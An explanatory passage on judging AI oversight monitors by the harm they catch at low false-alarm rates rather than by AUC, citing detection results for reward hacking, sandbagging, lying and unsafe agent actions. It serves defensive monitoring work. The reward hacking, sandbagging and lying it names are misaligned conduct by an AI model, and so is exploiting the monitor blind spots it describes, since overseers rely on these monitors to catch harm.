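Reviewers can read only so many alarms, so a monitor's practical value depends on how much harm it catches at a low false-alarm rate. Two hypothetical monitors each have an AUC of 0.90. Monitor A scores 80% of harmful transcripts above every harmless one and scores the other 20% no differently from harmless ones. Monitor B gives all harmful transcripts the same score, which is higher than 90% of harmless scores and lower than the other 10%.

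| Harmless transcripts flagged | Harm caught by A | Harm caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0% |
| 5% | 81% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 100% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

With 200,000 mostly harmless transcripts a month, a 1% false positive rate means about 2,000 false alarms, and A is clearly the better monitor at that rate. A company that could put 20,000 transcripts a month through a cheap second check would do better with B, which misses no harmful transcripts at a 10% false positive rate.

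Real monitors can come close to B. The AgentDojo monitor with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold Gao set for a 5% false-alarm rate. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as 9%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, which METR estimates its staff could handle during an evaluation, METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

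Choosing the monitor with the higher AUC can be a mistake. In one of Gao's settings, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, training a probe for low false-alarm rates reduced its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its detection rate at the 10% threshold from 78% to 81%. Gao calls the result exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses the AUC as its main measure and leaves strict false-alarm limits to future work. That is reasonable for a study of what a model's activations represent, but a company can't determine from the AUC alone whether it can use the detector.

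An audit with random selection can use its existing labels to estimate the share of harm caught, which is the total weight of the harmful transcripts above the threshold divided by the total weight of all harmful transcripts. Setting the threshold requires many independent harmless cases. Gao's formula requires at least 59 to be 95% confident that a threshold flags no more than 5% of harmless cases, and 299 for 1%. One of Gao's four settings had only 23, so Gao could not certify a threshold for it even at 10%, although its monitor had an AUC of 0.87.
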